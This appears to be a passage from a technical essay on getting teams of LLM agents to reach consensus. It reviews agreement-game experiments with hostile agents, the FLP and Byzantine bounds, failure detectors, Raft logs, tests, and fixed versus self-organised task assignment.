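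A capable model can recognise this problem on its own. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents on a grid had to take different roles from their neighbours, and each could roll a die. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to roll, explaining that a neighbour with the same role faces the same situation, so the conflict remains if both stay put. The model worked out why rolling would help, but the die still has to come from outside the model.

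### What happens when agents try to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents play a game. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent its current number and a short justification to all the others. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

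The game had none of the difficulties in the FLP proof. Messages always arrived, and all the agents acted in synchrony. Yet in 600 games without a hostile agent, only 41.6 per cent succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Most failed games ran out of time rather than ending with a wrong number.

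A few lines of code would succeed in every one of these games by having each agent adopt, after the first round, the lowest number it has seen. The agents failed because of poor judgement, and the wording of the prompt affected how often they failed. When the prompt did not mention that hostile agents might exist, the larger model's success rate rose from 59.1 to 75.4 per cent and it finished in half the time.

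In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fifteen honest agents faced a varying number of hostile ones. By the Byzantine bound, a suitable protocol can tolerate up to seven hostile agents, which would make 22 = 3 × 7 + 1 agents in total. The agents often failed well below that limit. With two hostile agents, they agreed in 1 of 10 trials at the usual setting, and with six they failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

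The researchers then put a standard filter between the agents. To handle up to *f* hostile agents, the filter sorts the numbers each agent receives and removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest before passing the rest to the model. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even when the filter was set for six hostile agents and there were none, success rose from 60 to 100 per cent, so the operator needs only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents.

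The filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents. This does not contradict the theorem, which means that above that bound, for any protocol, some strategy can defeat it. These hostile agents used a crude strategy of proposing numbers towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes them. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary who proposed more ordinary numbers could get past the filter.

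Both experiments used small models that did much worse than is theoretically possible. A better model, or ordinary code that runs a known algorithm, can close that gap below the bound, but neither can give a guarantee beyond it.

Results with stronger models support this. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), open models reached consensus only if agents could message the whole group or a majority agreed from the start. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached consensus when agents could message only their neighbours, because it passed on more about what its neighbours were doing. It could even do so without messages, by readily giving up its own choice to follow the majority, but never on a network of tight clusters joined by few links. An agent there sees mostly its own cluster, and a local majority is weak evidence of what the other clusters have chosen.

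*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports that teams of GPT-5.4 mini reached consensus in 9 rounds, teams of Claude Opus 4.8 in 11 and teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 14. This order doesn't match the models' general ability, so a stronger model may not reach consensus any faster once it can reach it.

The advice to wait a few months is therefore better than the essay suggests, at least for the failures people see today. Most of these failures come from poor judgement, and newer models avoid many of them. A newer model may also choose a sound protocol without being told to. But the author is right that somebody or something has to run that protocol, and that its limits won't change.

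### Protocols that work

Most practical systems avoid the FLP impossibility result by making assumptions about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* gives protocols that never let two honest participants decide differently, however late messages are, and that finish once messages start arriving within some time limit. The table gives the smallest team in which a deterministic protocol can tolerate *f* faulty agents.

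| How agents fail | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or not yet in force | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop | No minimum | 2*f* + 1 | Impossible, even for one fault |
| They lie, but sign their messages | No minimum | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible, even for one fault |
| They lie, and messages are unsigned | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible, even for one fault |

The first row requires 2*f* + 1 agents because, in a team of 2*f*, either half must be able to decide alone in case the other has stopped. If the network has only delayed the messages between them, the two halves may decide differently.

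In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg put the assumption about time into a separate component, a failure detector, which keeps a possibly mistaken list of participants it suspects have crashed. Consensus is possible if most participants keep running and the detector eventually meets two conditions: each crashed participant is permanently suspected by at least one running participant, and at least one running participant is no longer suspected by any other.

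A failure detector usually has every participant send regular "alive" messages, and it keeps a list of suspected failures. A participant that misses a deadline goes on the list. If a message from that participant arrives later, the detector removes the participant from the list and gives it a longer deadline next time. A detector that keeps making mistakes can delay the decision forever, but it can't cause two different decisions.

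The essay suggests letting agents check which of their colleagues' processes are still running on a shared machine, but notes that a process can be alive while its agent is stuck in a tool call that never ends. The other agents would then not suspect a failure and might wait indefinitely. It is safer for the harness to send the "alive" message only when the agent completes a step. An agent on a long step will sometimes look dead, but this only causes a delay.

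For a long series of decisions, engineers often use a leader and a replicated log. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used design. A cluster of five servers elects a leader, which adds each decision to a numbered log and copies it to the others. A decision is final once three of the five have it. If the others stop hearing from the leader, they elect a new one, and each waits a random time before standing so that votes rarely split. Wrong clocks and long delays can stall the cluster, but they cannot make two servers disagree about a final decision.

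A team of agents could use such a log without running Raft themselves. The harness would add a decision such as "weights in grams" as entry 14, and every agent would read the log before changing shared code. Like Zanzibar's voting copies, the Raft cluster stops if it loses its majority. Raft also assumes that servers may crash but do not send false information, and it copies decisions without checking whether they are good.

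Tests can catch some foolish decisions. The essay recommends them because they turn a misreading into something like a crash. Instead of delivering a shopping list in ounces, the agent delivers nothing until the test passes. In the middle column of the table, this lowers the required team size from 3*f* + 1 to 2*f* + 1. But a test catches only the errors it checks for, and if a copy of the same model wrote the test from the same ambiguous prompt, the test may require ounces too.

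Dividing the work so that agents have less to agree on is often more efficient. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams whose tasks were assigned in advance with teams that chose their own, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The self-organising agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work, and started functions before the code they depended on existed. Their median run had 19 failed tests, against 4 with assigned tasks. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks.

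A drawback of fixed assignments is that no other agent can take over a slow agent's task. The typical wait for the slowest agent in each round rose from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds. If an agent stops altogether, its task stays undone until the coordinator reassigns it.
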